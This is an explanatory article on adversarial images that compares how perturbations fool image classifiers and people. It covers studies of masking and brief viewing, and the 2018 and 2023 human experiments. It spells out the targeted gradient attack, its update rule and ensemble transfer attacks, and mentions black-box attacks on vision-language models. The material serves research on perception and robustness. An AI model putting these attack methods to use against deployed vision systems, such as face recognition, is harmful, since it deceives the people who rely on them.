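# Adversarial images for people: what illusions, ambiguous pictures and brief viewing show about attacks on human vision

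## What would count as an adversarial image for a person?

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a person or program will misclassify it. The idea comes from machine learning, where programs do the classifying. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace early cases to spam filters in 2004 and the modern form to 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to compute such alterations against neural networks. The alterations were often so slight that people didn't notice them and still named the object correctly. That left the impression that only machines have this weakness. Whether that is right depends partly on experiments and partly on what counts as an adversarial image for a person.

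People often misjudge pictures, so it helps to distinguish three kinds. A visual illusion misleads nearly everyone in the same way. In the Kanizsa triangle, for example, three notched discs make people see a white triangle whose edges nobody drew. An ambiguous image supports two or more incompatible interpretations about equally well, so viewers disagree about what it shows. A 2015 photograph of a dress, for example, looked blue and black to some people and white and gold to others. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed by optimisation to make a classifier give a wrong answer or one the attacker chose.

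*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats illusions as the older human parallel to adversarial examples, because researchers have long used them to uncover priors, the assumptions about the world that a visual system brings to an image. But Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that familiar illusions do not look like small changes to ordinary photographs, and that nobody found them by optimising against a network.

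### From pixels to a wrong answer

A colour photograph 256 pixels on a side is a list of 196,608 numbers between 0 and 255, which give the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel. An image classifier turns that list into a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. For a photograph of bananas, it might give 97% to "banana" and almost nothing to "crocodile".

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard attack. Any change to the picture, even a little more red in one pixel, shifts the network's probabilities slightly. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate, for all 196,608 numbers in the picture at once, how much and in which direction changing each one would shift the probability of "crocodile". This list of slopes is the gradient. The attacker nudges every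 number in the direction that raises the probability, recalculates the gradient for the new picture and repeats, keeping each number within a set distance of its original value.

Write x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one, t for the class the attacker wants, and P(t | x′) for the probability that the network assigns to that class. The targeted objective is then

minimise −log P(t | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

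The quantity −log P is large when the probability is near zero and falls to zero as the probability approaches one, so driving it down drives "crocodile" up. The constraint allows no number in the list to change by more than ε. Elsayed and colleagues, who made pictures this way to show to people, repeated one simple step:

x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(gradient of −log P), x − ε, x + ε)

Each number moves up or down by a fixed amount α (2 units in the study), depending on the sign of its slope. The clip operation then moves any number that has passed the limit back to it.

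This is a targeted perturbation, because it aims at one chosen wrong answer. An untargeted perturbation only lowers the probability of the right class, whichever wrong answer results. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example where the difference matters. An intruder at a door with face recognition has to be mistaken for somebody with access, because being mistaken for a random stranger wouldn't open the door.

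The banana example comes from a real experiment. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), Wichmann and Geirhos ran the targeted attack on ResNet-50, a standard network, meaning one trained without adversarial perturbations. The attack changed no pixel value by more than 1% of its range, about 2.5 units out of 255, but it made the network label versions of the same photograph "baseball", "power drill" and "crocodile". Robust networks, which are trained on adversarially perturbed images so that small perturbations change their answers less, have since improved but remain vulnerable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robust networks that classify 71 to 80% of unaltered photographs correctly. Under attack with ε = 4, the limit used in their training,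 they classify only 42 to 62% correctly.

Such faint nudges can suffice because their effects add up across the picture. Suppose for simplicity that all d numbers in the picture have slopes of the same size s. Moving every number by ε in the helpful direction changes the output by about ε·s·d. Random nudges of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically change it by only about ε·s·√d. For a picture with 196,608 numbers, √d is about 443, so the computed pattern changes the output about 443 times as much as random noise of equal strength.

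*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a related result for convolutional networks (a classic design for images) with random weights. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step flips the network's two-way classification, typically at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d from the original, which is essentially as close as possible. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth internal functions and layers that do not widen much. Because these networks are untrained, bad training data cannot be the whole explanation for their vulnerability.

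### Size and visibility

Researchers limit perturbation size in one of two ways. The L-infinity measure, written ε, is the largest change to any single pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. The L2 measure is the square root of the summed squared changes:

L∞ = max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

L-infinity and L2 can rank the same changes in opposite order. Shifting every value in the 256-pixel-square picture by 2 units gives an L-infinity size of 2 and an L2 size of about 887. Raising a single value by 200 gives a size of 200 on both measures. The shift across the whole picture is therefore the smaller change by L-infinity but the larger one by L2.

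Neither measure tells an experimenter what people will notice. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, argues that pixel distance is not a reliable guide to perceived similarity, and that researchers must test the connection instead of assuming it. What data there are support him. In pilot work for *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study using brain scans, ε = 5 fell below the level at which people could detect the noise. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports on people who knew that some pictures were perturbed and looked for the signs: they flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures at ε = 16 and 27% at ε = 8. (They also flagged some clean ones, so these rates overstate real detection.)

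The method of attack mattered at least as much as ε. In another test, ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four methods, all at ε = 16. Asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered, they picked 84% of the pictures from one method and about 30% from each of two others.

### Nobody has the gradient of a brain

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can open up the network and differentiate it, which isn't possible with a brain. When a program is closed, attackers can instead submit many slightly different pictures, record the outputs and estimate the slopes from those. Recent attacks of this kind typically take under 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

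In principle, one could question a person in the same way. Wichmann and Geirhos explain that the usual methods fail with people because human perception is partly random and each response depends on what the viewer saw before. A typical program returns the same probabilities every time it gets the same picture, whereas a person only presses a button, may press the other one next time, and has by then already seen the picture. Participants in the study by Elsayed and colleagues completed between 140 and 950 trials each, which might not be enough to find a single perturbation even if their answers were free of noise.

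That leaves transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one system also works against another that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker builds or borrows a substitute network, runs the gradient attack on it, and hopes the result carries over. It often does between networks, especially when the attacker optimises against several at once. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment with five image classifiers, in which untargeted perturbations computed on four reduced the fifth's accuracy to 0 to 6%. Attacks on systems that the attacker cannot inspect have since extended to large vision-language models, as in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*.

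An attack on a person uses the same method, with networks as the substitutes and a human viewer as the target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, one common explanation for transfer is that different networks learn overlapping boundaries between classes. Experiments can test whether human vision shares enough of those boundaries for an attack to work, but a positive result is more conclusive than a negative one. If a transferred perturbation sways people, they are vulnerable to at least that one. If it doesn't, they may be immune, or they may be vulnerable to other perturbations that can't be found using existing networks. Elsayed and colleagues leave both possibilities open for viewers with unlimited time.

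### A mistake by whose standard?

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", acknowledges that it has no agreed definition. He prefers to define it as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adopts the same definition, but notes that recent work had often used the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. Elsayed and colleagues start from the broad definition and draw two consequences from it, both of which are needed to ask the question about people.

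Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial image by the mistake it causes, not by disagreement with human judgement. If the definition required such disagreement, no image could be adversarial for people, because they cannot disagree with themselves when they are the standard. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formal definition that has this problem. It uses a classifier h and a ground truth g, which represents how a human would classify the picture. An altered picture x′ is adversarial if it lies close to the original x, g assigns both pictures to the same class, and h classifies x correctly but x′ wrongly. If h is also the human, then h = g and no picture can satisfy all the conditions. Elsayed and colleagues prefer the example of spotting prime numbers, where a hurried person may well be wrong and the right answer does not depend on anybody's opinion.

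The change that makes an image adversarial does not have to be invisible. A change that alters how a person classifies an image has altered what that person perceives, so requiring it to be imperceptible would exclude people by definition. Goodfellow goes further and counts a photograph with no perturbation. He set up the photograph, which shows an apple in a mesh bag, to confuse a leading vision model of 2018, and the model's only tag for it was "material".

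Photographs, however, have nothing like arithmetic to determine the right answer, and a perturbed photograph no longer records a real scene. Researchers usually keep the label that people gave the unaltered image and count any other answer as a mistake, which saves labelling every attacked picture by hand. This is sound only while the perturbation is too small to change the object. Wichmann and Geirhos remark that a large enough ε lets the attacker replace the bananas with a picture of a crocodile, and then "crocodile" is correct.

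The choice of distance measure also matters. Goodfellow compares images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. In L2, a certain 4 and a certain 9 are only 2.83 apart, while a 4 with random noise added is 4.8 from the original, even though it is still a 4. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a change of digit. L-infinity orders these changes more sensibly, because the noise is a change of 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart.

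When people are the target, unhurried viewers have to supply the correct label, and the viewer under test supplies the answer. Elsayed and colleagues tested people under time pressure and relied on the judgement of people who were not rushed for the label. They questioned whether they had fooled anyone or had instead changed the true class of the image.

### Measuring an influence that nobody notices

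Someone asked what a faintly perturbed photograph of bananas shows will say bananas, and that answer won't reveal any slight pull towards "crocodile". Experimenters therefore use forced choice, a task in which the viewer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Pure guessing among k answers is right 1/k of the time. This rate is called chance, and it is 50% with two answers and 10% with ten. Because the viewer has to choose, even weak evidence can change a response, and over many responses these changes add up to a departure from chance.

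Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one photograph, perturbed towards different classes, and asked questions such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. At ε = 2, people chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time. That is only two more choices in a hundred than guessing would give, too few for viewers to notice in their own behaviour. One interpretation is that the perturbation decided 4% of the trials and viewers guessed on the rest, since 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52.

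A bias too small for viewers to notice can still be detected statistically with enough answers. If answers are independent, the standard error of a proportion near one half is √(0.25/n). With 100 answers that is 5 percentage points, so 52% can't be distinguished from chance. With 10,000 it is half a point, and 52% lies four standard errors from chance. Veerabadran and colleagues had 389 participants in this experiment, and the bias at ε = 2 was statistically reliable. Other studies use fewer people and more trials per person. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), 20 volunteers judged duck-rabbit pictures in 300 trials each, so that the experimenters could study biases within individual viewers.

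Forced choice hides what the viewer would otherwise have said. Someone who plainly sees an omelette still has to choose, so the choice is not evidence that they saw a cat. Borji adds a "cannot tell" button partly for this reason, and Reznik and colleagues have participants mark each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. The omelette question also has no correct answer, so a bias in the answers shows influence but not, strictly, a mistake. To show a mistake, an experiment has to offer the true class as an option and find that the perturbation makes people miss it more often.

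Wichmann and Geirhos set a stricter standard. For them, a convincing adversarial example for people would start from an arbitrary picture that viewers recognise easily, and a tiny perturbation would make viewers see it as an arbitrary class chosen in advance. In 2023 they thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that any such image exists. A reliable two-point bias falls far short of this standard, but it does refute the claim that these perturbations are mere noise to human eyes.

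## How does viewing time change what people can recognise?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbed photographs could mislead people under time pressure because of how recognition develops over the first few tenths of a second. People move their eyes three or four times a second, so an ordinary look at one spot lasts around 300 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second), but recognition can be quicker. When experimenters flashed photographs for 20 ms and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal, the fastest reliable responses came within 300 ms, including movement time. The brain's electrical activity differed between pictures with and without animals after about 150 ms.

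### What a mask interrupts

After a picture has been on the screen for 20 ms, a trace of it may last in the visual system for another 200 to 300 ms. If the screen then goes blank, the brain can keep working on that trace, which makes the picture easy to see. If another picture appears in the same place, it drives many of the same brain cells and disrupts the processing of the first. In psychology, masking means showing a pattern right after an image to interrupt the brain's processing of it.

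*Briefly Flashed Scenes Can Be Stored in Long-Term Memory* describes an experiment in which people saw 16 pictures for 110 ms each, and only the gap between pictures changed. When a new picture began every 1,500 ms, people later recognised 92.5% of the pictures. When the pictures followed one another without a gap, people recognised only 25%.

A gapless stream like this is an example of rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), in which pictures appear one after another in the same place, each for a fraction of a second. In a typical trial, the viewer looks at a cross, watches six or more pictures and then says whether a particular target was among them. The target is never first or last, so there is always a picture directly before and after it. The method goes back to the psychologist Mary Potter. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* describes early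 work in which she and Levy showed people sequences of 16 magazine photographs at up to eight a second.

Masking interests vision scientists because the brain processes an image in stages. Signals travel from the eye to the early visual cortex, where cells respond to edges and lines, and then through several more areas to the inferior temporal cortex, where the pattern of activity indicates which object is in view. This first one-way pass is called feedforward processing. Recurrent processing comes later and uses connections that run back down the pathway or sideways within an area. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, published in 2025, every feedforward connection in the pathway has at least one recurrent counterpart.

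A signal takes roughly 10 ms to get from one stage of the visual system to the next. A round trip from the early visual cortex to the higher areas and back involves about five such steps, so it should take at least 50 ms. If a mask replaces the picture sooner than that and people still recognise it, the first pass would seem to be enough. But feedback between neighbouring areas can act within 10 ms, as *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* pointed out in 2014, so even a very short exposure allows some recurrent processing.

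### Thirteen milliseconds a picture

In 2014 Potter's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for the shortest exposure at which people could still pick out a picture by its meaning. The group showed streams of six pictures, with each picture lasting 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms. Viewers had never seen the pictures and were given only a short name for the target, such as "swan", "traffic jam" or "bear catching fish". Sixteen people read the name just before the stream and another sixteen just after. They answered yes or no to whether the target had appeared, and if it had, they then chose between two pictures that both fitted the name. A second experiment, with 32 new people, used streams of twelve.

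The group scored detection with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure that separates sensitivity from a general habit of saying yes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people say yes when the target is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say yes when it isn't. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of zero means people say yes equally often whether or not the target is present. A person with 64% hits and 36% false alarms has a d′ of about 0.7.

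People detected the named picture at above-chance rates at every duration, whether they got the name before or after the stream and whether the stream had six or twelve pictures. With six pictures, d′ at 13 ms, estimated from the reported test statistics, was about 0.7 for people who got the name first and 1.1 for those who got it afterwards. The 1.1 seems to be high by chance, since the same sixteen people scored only about 0.7 at 27 ms. With twelve pictures, the values at 13 ms were about 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. Averaged over all four durations, d′ was 1.33 for six pictures and 1.06 for twelve. Knowing the name in advance helped a great deal at 80 ms but not at 13 ms.

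When people said they had seen the target in a stream of six pictures, they then chose the right one of two matching pictures 73% of the time, so they had evidently remembered something more specific than the idea of, say, a swan. When they had missed the target, they chose correctly 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Potter's group concluded that one feedforward pass is enough, on some trials, to extract what a picture is about. They argued that if recognition needed the long feedback loop, detection should have collapsed once exposures fell below about 50 ms, but it declined gradually. People could also still detect pictures at 13 and 27 ms when they read the name afterwards, so the group argued that recognition without feedback didn't depend on the name tuning the visual system in advance. They acknowledged that the results could not entirely rule out feedback.

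A name given after the picture may still help people recognise it, though. preLights' *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace*, a summary of a preprint, describes an experiment in which people watched a rapid series of masks and a word briefly appeared among them. A related cue afterwards made people better at identifying the word and at detecting that there had been one. The preprint's hypothesis is that the mask erases the word's visual details and the cue revives its meaning. If the same is true of pictures, success with a late name shows that people don't need advance notice, but not that the first pass was enough by itself.

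### Better masks

The argument also depends on each picture stopping the brain from processing the one before it. Two psychologists in Melbourne doubted this in 2016 because many photographs contain large areas without sharp edges, such as open sky, which would do little to mask the corresponding part of the target. The brain could then keep processing that part well after the nominal 13 ms.

They repeated the six-picture experiment four times, with sixteen new people each time, and showed the target's name both before and after the stream to make the target easier to detect. In one version the other five images were photographs, as in the MIT experiment. In the other three they were random noise with roughly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a natural scene, overlapping coloured squares, or a dense tangle of coloured lines with sharp edges everywhere. The table gives the durations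 at which detection was reliably above chance.

| Images around the target | 13 ms | 27 ms | 53 ms | 80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Noise | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coloured squares | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Coloured lines | no | no | yes | yes |

The first row reproduces the MIT result, so the disagreement is not about the data. With lines as masks, the ability disappeared at the two shortest durations. This is stronger evidence than a failure to find an effect usually gives, because the statistical comparison favoured no detection over some detection by 12 to 1 at 13 ms and by 5 to 1 at 27 ms. With squares as masks, the odds at 13 ms were only 1.6 to 1, too close to favour either conclusion clearly.

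At 53 and 80 ms, however, people did better with lines around the target than with photographs, so lines were not always the stronger mask. The Melbourne pair suggested that a mask works best on the areas it excites most. Lines excite the early visual cortex, which processes the target in the first few tens of milliseconds, whereas photographs of objects excite higher areas, which process it later. In an older study that fits the revised limit, Potter and Faulconer surrounded simple drawings with masks made of random lines and pieces of letters, and people needed 44 ms to identify half of the drawings.

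People may have failed at 27 ms because the first pass needs more than 27 ms of input or because a strong mask slows it down, so the failure doesn't prove that recognition needs feedback. In 2017, one of the two Melbourne researchers kept the line masks, used durations from 23.5 to 82 ms and estimated the shortest one at which people scored above zero. It was 31 ms for matching a photograph, 35 ms for judging whether a scene fitted a category such as "airport", about 30 ms for the orientation of a single line and about 41 ms for its colour. These estimates did not differ reliably from one another. If scenes needed feedback and single lines didn't, scenes should have taken 20 to 30 ms longer. He concluded that people can get the gist of a scene in one feedforward pass.

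So the best-known critic of the 13 ms figure ended up supporting the idea behind it. His support depends on people seeing the colour and tilt of a line without feedback, which some theories of conscious vision deny. As a check, he also asked people to decide whether a display held exactly six lines, which should need feedback, and they could not do it even at 82 ms. This check is weak because counting is also hard for other reasons.

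Researchers on Potter's side of the debate continued to find that people could detect pictures at very short exposures. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* summarises work by Hagmann and Potter, who reported above-chance performance below 80 ms in streams of six pictures, whether the pictures were in colour, in greyscale or blurred. In a 2018 experiment with volunteers from MIT, people again recognised photographs at 13 ms. Both experiments used other pictures as the masks, so the objection still applies. The part of the original claim that still holds is that people can extract meaning from a photograph in a fast stream of photographs. It is doubtful that they can do so from 13 ms of effective input, and a safer figure is somewhere between 30 and 50 ms.

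### Two waves of activity

Button presses can't show whether feedback took place during these streams. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (Mohsenzadeh et al., 2018) looked for it with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Seventeen people watched streams of eleven pictures, each shown for 17 or 34 ms, and reported whether one was a face. The sixth picture was the target, either one of 12 faces or one of 12 objects. People did well, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.95 at 17 ms and 3.58 at 34 ms.

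The researchers then trained a program to identify from the recordings which of two targets a person had seen. The table shows how long after the target appeared the program was most accurate, and when its accuracy on pairs of a face and an object most exceeded its accuracy on pairs from the same category. For comparison, the top row comes from an experiment in which other people saw each of the same pictures on its own for half a second.

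| Time per picture | Best separation of individual pictures | Best separation of faces from objects |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms, shown singly | 121 ms | 136 ms |
| 34 ms, in a stream | 100 ms | 169 ms |
| 17 ms, in a stream | 96 ms | 197 ms |

When each picture was shown for less time, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, which suggests that the next picture had cut it off, but information about the picture's category emerged later. A simple relay from one area to the next would not produce this pattern, because cutting the first stage short would not delay the last. Mohsenzadeh et al. interpret the delay as extra recurrent processing that makes up for poor early input.

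To find out where this happened, the researchers matched the recordings to brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. In the 34 ms streams, activity in the early visual cortex peaked at 87 ms and again at 169 ms, with the second peak within 3 ms of the peak in the inferior temporal cortex. This second peak would be expected if higher areas were sending signals back down. In the 17 ms streams, a similar later peak at 202 ms was not statistically significant.

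This weakens the 2014 argument in another way, because fast streams evidently do not block feedback. They suppress the sustained activity that normally follows the first wave, and they seem to make the brain rely more on feedback afterwards. Mohsenzadeh et al. also used photographs as masks, and did not establish whether the later activity would persist with stronger masks.

### Some pictures need longer

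All these limits are averages over many pictures, and pictures vary a great deal. The 2018 MIT experiment compared photographs that people tend to remember with ones they tend to forget. Recognition of the memorable photographs improved steadily as viewing time increased from 13 to 80 ms. Recognition of the forgettable ones stayed flat over that range and improved only with exposures beyond about 120 ms.

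Much of the research on why some pictures take longer to recognise points to recurrent processing. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* concludes that the first pass of visual processing is largely enough for clear objects, even when their position, size, pose and lighting vary, and that feedback helps when something hides or degrades them. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) makes a similar distinction and counts partly hidden objects among those that need more than one pass.

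Kar et al. (2019) used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with only feedforward connections, to find difficult images. They showed 1,320 images for 100 ms each to 88 people and two monkeys, who had to choose which of two objects each image contained, and gave AlexNet the same task. The monkeys did far better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about as well as AlexNet on 149 "control" images. The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex and measured how long it took before the object could be identified from the activity there as accurately as the monkeys identified it. This took 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

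The cells began responding to both sets at almost the same moment, so the extra 30 ms was not a delay in the signal's arrival. AlexNet's internal activity predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the early part of the cells' response but under 20% in the later part, as one would expect if something other than a feedforward pass shaped the later part.

Masking gave Kar et al. a further test. They followed each image with a meaningless scrambled picture for half a second and compared d′ on control and challenge images:

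| Exposure before the mask | Advantage of control over challenge images (d′) |
|---|---|
| 34 ms | 0.50 |
| 67 ms | 0.81 |
| 100 ms | 0.33 |
| 167 ms | 0.40 |
| 267 ms | −0.02 |

Interrupting the brain's processing therefore impaired recognition more for images that took longer to solve, and the difference was gone by 267 ms. It's less certain that the extra processing has to be recurrent. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did, and so did a small recurrent network. The researchers infer that extra layers can do the same job as repeated passes through a few layers. Deeper networks also left fewer challenge images, but the monkeys' brains took even longer to solve those that remained. AlexNet is now of historical interest, but *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* still links recurrence to ambiguous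 and complex pictures.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to see each picture to recognise the object in it. Online participants viewed 4,771 photographs of household objects for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds. After each photograph they saw a mask, then had to choose the object's name from 50 options, where chance is 2%. Seven people judged each photograph at each duration, and no one saw the same photograph twice. A photograph's minimum viewing time was the shortest duration at which at least half of the seven chose correctly. Easy pictures tended to show typical examples of their class. Difficult ones had odd lighting, hidden parts, blur or something unusual about the object, but human labels for such features did not predict the minimum viewing time.

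Mayo and colleagues also measured how large an adversarial perturbation had to be to change a correct answer from ResNet-50, a standard network. Much smaller perturbations were enough for photographs that people needed longer to recognise. Perhaps these photographs lie close to a boundary between classes for both people and networks, but the study did not test the perturbed versions on people. Models available in 2023 also lost accuracy on the photographs that took people longer, while people in the laboratory, given 10 seconds, were nearly perfect even on the hardest. Of the models tested, CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to the human pattern.

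*Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) extends the idea from single objects to whole scenes. It uses a model to score how hard each of 277 pictures is to understand, many of them showing people interacting. It compares the scores with how long people take to say that they have understood a scene, and with how well they describe a scene that disappears after two or four eye movements. For pictures like these, it may be useful to measure viewing time by the number of eye movements.

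Mayo and colleagues also found a problem that affects any online experiment with short exposures. When they repeated part of the study in the laboratory with 12 people and a fast monitor, accuracy at 17 ms was half what it had been online. The likely reason is that many home monitors fade pictures in and out, so a "17 ms" picture is displayed for about twice as long.

### What a short exposure does for an experimenter

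A short exposure makes weak influences easier to measure. Suppose a perturbation lowers a viewer's d′ by 0.2. In a yes-or-no task with the target present on half the trials, an unbiased viewer is right on a proportion Φ(d′/2) of trials, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If a long look gives a d′ of 4, the perturbation lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 97.1%, a drop that an experimenter would probably miss. If a brief masked look gives a d′ of 1, accuracy falls from 69.1% to 65.5%, which is six times as large a drop for the same change in d′.

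A short exposure followed by a mask also limits recurrent processing. If the first pass of visual processing makes the kind of mistake that a feedforward network makes, and feedback normally corrects it, then people would make that mistake after a brief look but not after a longer one. This would be a more interesting finding, because it would mean that people share the network's vulnerability but have an additional defence against it.

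Both accounts predict that a perturbation will have more effect in a brief look, such as the 63 ms for which Elsayed and colleagues showed perturbed photographs, than in a long one. Shortening the exposure changes the factors in both accounts at once. Mohsenzadeh et al. say early recurrent activity was reduced in their fast streams because the brain had collected less evidence about the picture and because the next picture interrupted processing.

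Lowering accuracy in another way, such as reducing the picture's contrast while leaving it up, also changes both things, because degraded pictures seem to call for more recurrent processing. Changing the mask while keeping the exposure fixed doesn't solve the problem either, since a stronger mask may also slow the first pass. Longer exposures partly solve it. If a perturbation still influences people when they have had time for feedback, its effect can't depend on cutting feedback short. Later experimenters have tested perturbed pictures at 100 to 800 ms.

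## Do perturbations built to fool networks also sway people?

Most of the evidence comes from two studies. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues flashed strongly perturbed photographs at people and counted their mistakes. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues used much fainter perturbations, let people look for as long as they liked, and mostly asked them to compare two pictures instead of naming one. All seven researchers from the 2018 study also worked on the 2023 study, so the later work is partly a response to objections to their own experiment.

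### How the 2018 team made its pictures

Elsayed and colleagues had to rely on transfer. To make it more likely, they attacked ten standard networks at once, all from the then widely used Inception and ResNet families, and put an extra layer in front of the networks to imitate the blur of the eye.

If P_k(y | x) is the probability that network k gives to class y, they combined the ten networks like this:

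P_ens(y | x) ∝ exp( (1/10) · Σ log P_k(y | x) )

This is a geometric mean, scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Because it averages logarithms, it in effect averages the networks' slopes, so a change that sways only one of the ten networks has a tenth of the effect of a change that sways them all. The attack therefore tends towards changes that sway the networks together, which the researchers hoped would also sway people.

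The blurring layer imitates human vision, which picks up fine detail only in roughly the central 5 degrees and gets steadily less sharp outside that. Without this layer, a perturbation that relied on fine detail near the edge of a picture could fool a network but be invisible to the viewer. In the experiment, the picture was about 15 cm wide and 61 cm away, so it spanned 14.2 degrees. The team used measurements from macaque monkeys to work out how much to blur each point. The gradient passes through this layer like any other, so the attack concentrates on changes that an eye could pick up.

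The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labelled classes, many as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The team merged some of these into six familiar classes and arranged them in pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They removed photographs that people could have sorted by colour alone, such as those with a large green lawn, which almost always showed dogs.

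For the main test, the team kept a perturbed picture only if it fooled all ten networks. They then tried their pictures on two other networks that they had not used to make them, including an early robust network. The attack succeeded against these two between 57% and 89% of the time.

### Four conditions

Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial they looked at a cross, then saw a single photograph (not an RSVP stream) for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed as masks, each lasting 20 ms. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog".

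In the clean condition, people saw the photograph without a perturbation, which gives the error rate from the short exposure alone. The team had already compressed the pixel values to between 40 and 215 so that a perturbation could not push any below 0 or above 255.

In the adversarial condition, the team perturbed cat images towards "dog" and dog images towards "cat", with ε = 32. These perturbations were visible on the screen and sixteen times the size of the smallest in the 2023 study. The team chose this size to make transfer to people as likely as possible while keeping the object recognisable to anyone with time to look.

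If people make more mistakes on these pictures than on clean ones, that doesn't prove much, because any strong pattern makes a photograph harder to recognize. The team therefore included a flipped condition, in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and the same mix of coarse and fine detail, but it no longer lines up with the picture, so a stroke computed for a dog's ear might land beside its paws. Flipping made the attack almost useless against the two further networks, with the flipped perturbations changing at most 1.5% of their answers. If people do worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, the amount of disturbance cannot be the reason.

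The last condition forced people to make a mistake. They might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards either "cat" or "dog" with ε = 40, and still have to answer "cat" or "dog". A perturbation that only degraded the aeroplane would not favour either answer. The team perturbed equal numbers of pictures towards each class, so somebody who always pressed "dog" would match the target only half the time.

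### What people did in 2018

In the forced-mistake condition, people chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, and each difference from chance was statistically reliable. The bias was largest for spiders and snakes and smallest for broccoli and cabbage.

People also made more mistakes when the correct answer was available. The table shows how many people were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on each of the other two kinds.

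| Pair | People tested | Worse on adversarial than on clean | Worse on adversarial than on flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The right-hand column matters more, and its evidence for cats and dogs is modest. If flipping made no difference, about half of the 35 people would do worse on the adversarial pictures, and 22 or more would do so about 9% of the time by chance. But counting people doesn't show how much worse each person did. Averaged over all trials, the difference between adversarial and flipped pictures was highly reliable for cats and dogs and for vegetables (p < 0.001), and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

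Elsayed and colleagues sorted the forced-mistake trials into thirds by reaction time, and found a reliable bias towards the targeted class when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. They suggest that people felt more confident when the perturbation had worked on them, and so answered faster. Quick answers may instead depend more on the first feedforward pass, while slow ones leave time for feedback to correct it. Or perhaps the slow answers came mostly from trials on which people saw almost nothing and guessed. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and finding a reliable effect in one set of trials but not in another doesn't establish that the two sets differ.

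The pairs with the strongest bias also had the fastest answers, but with only three pairs this is weak evidence. When the correct class was one of the options, by contrast, people tended to take longer over adversarial pictures than over clean or flipped ones, though only two of those comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the cat in the photograph then competed with the "dog" in the perturbation, whereas an aeroplane supports neither answer.

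### The obstruction objection

Veerabadran and colleagues reanalyzed the brief-exposure data by comparing each person's error rates on adversarial and flipped pictures. Error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial pictures (95% confidence interval). This is a better test than pooling all the trials, because a few people who completed many trials can't dominate the result. It still somewhat overstates the amount of independent evidence, since the 91 comparisons came from only 38 people, most of whom did more than one pair of classes.

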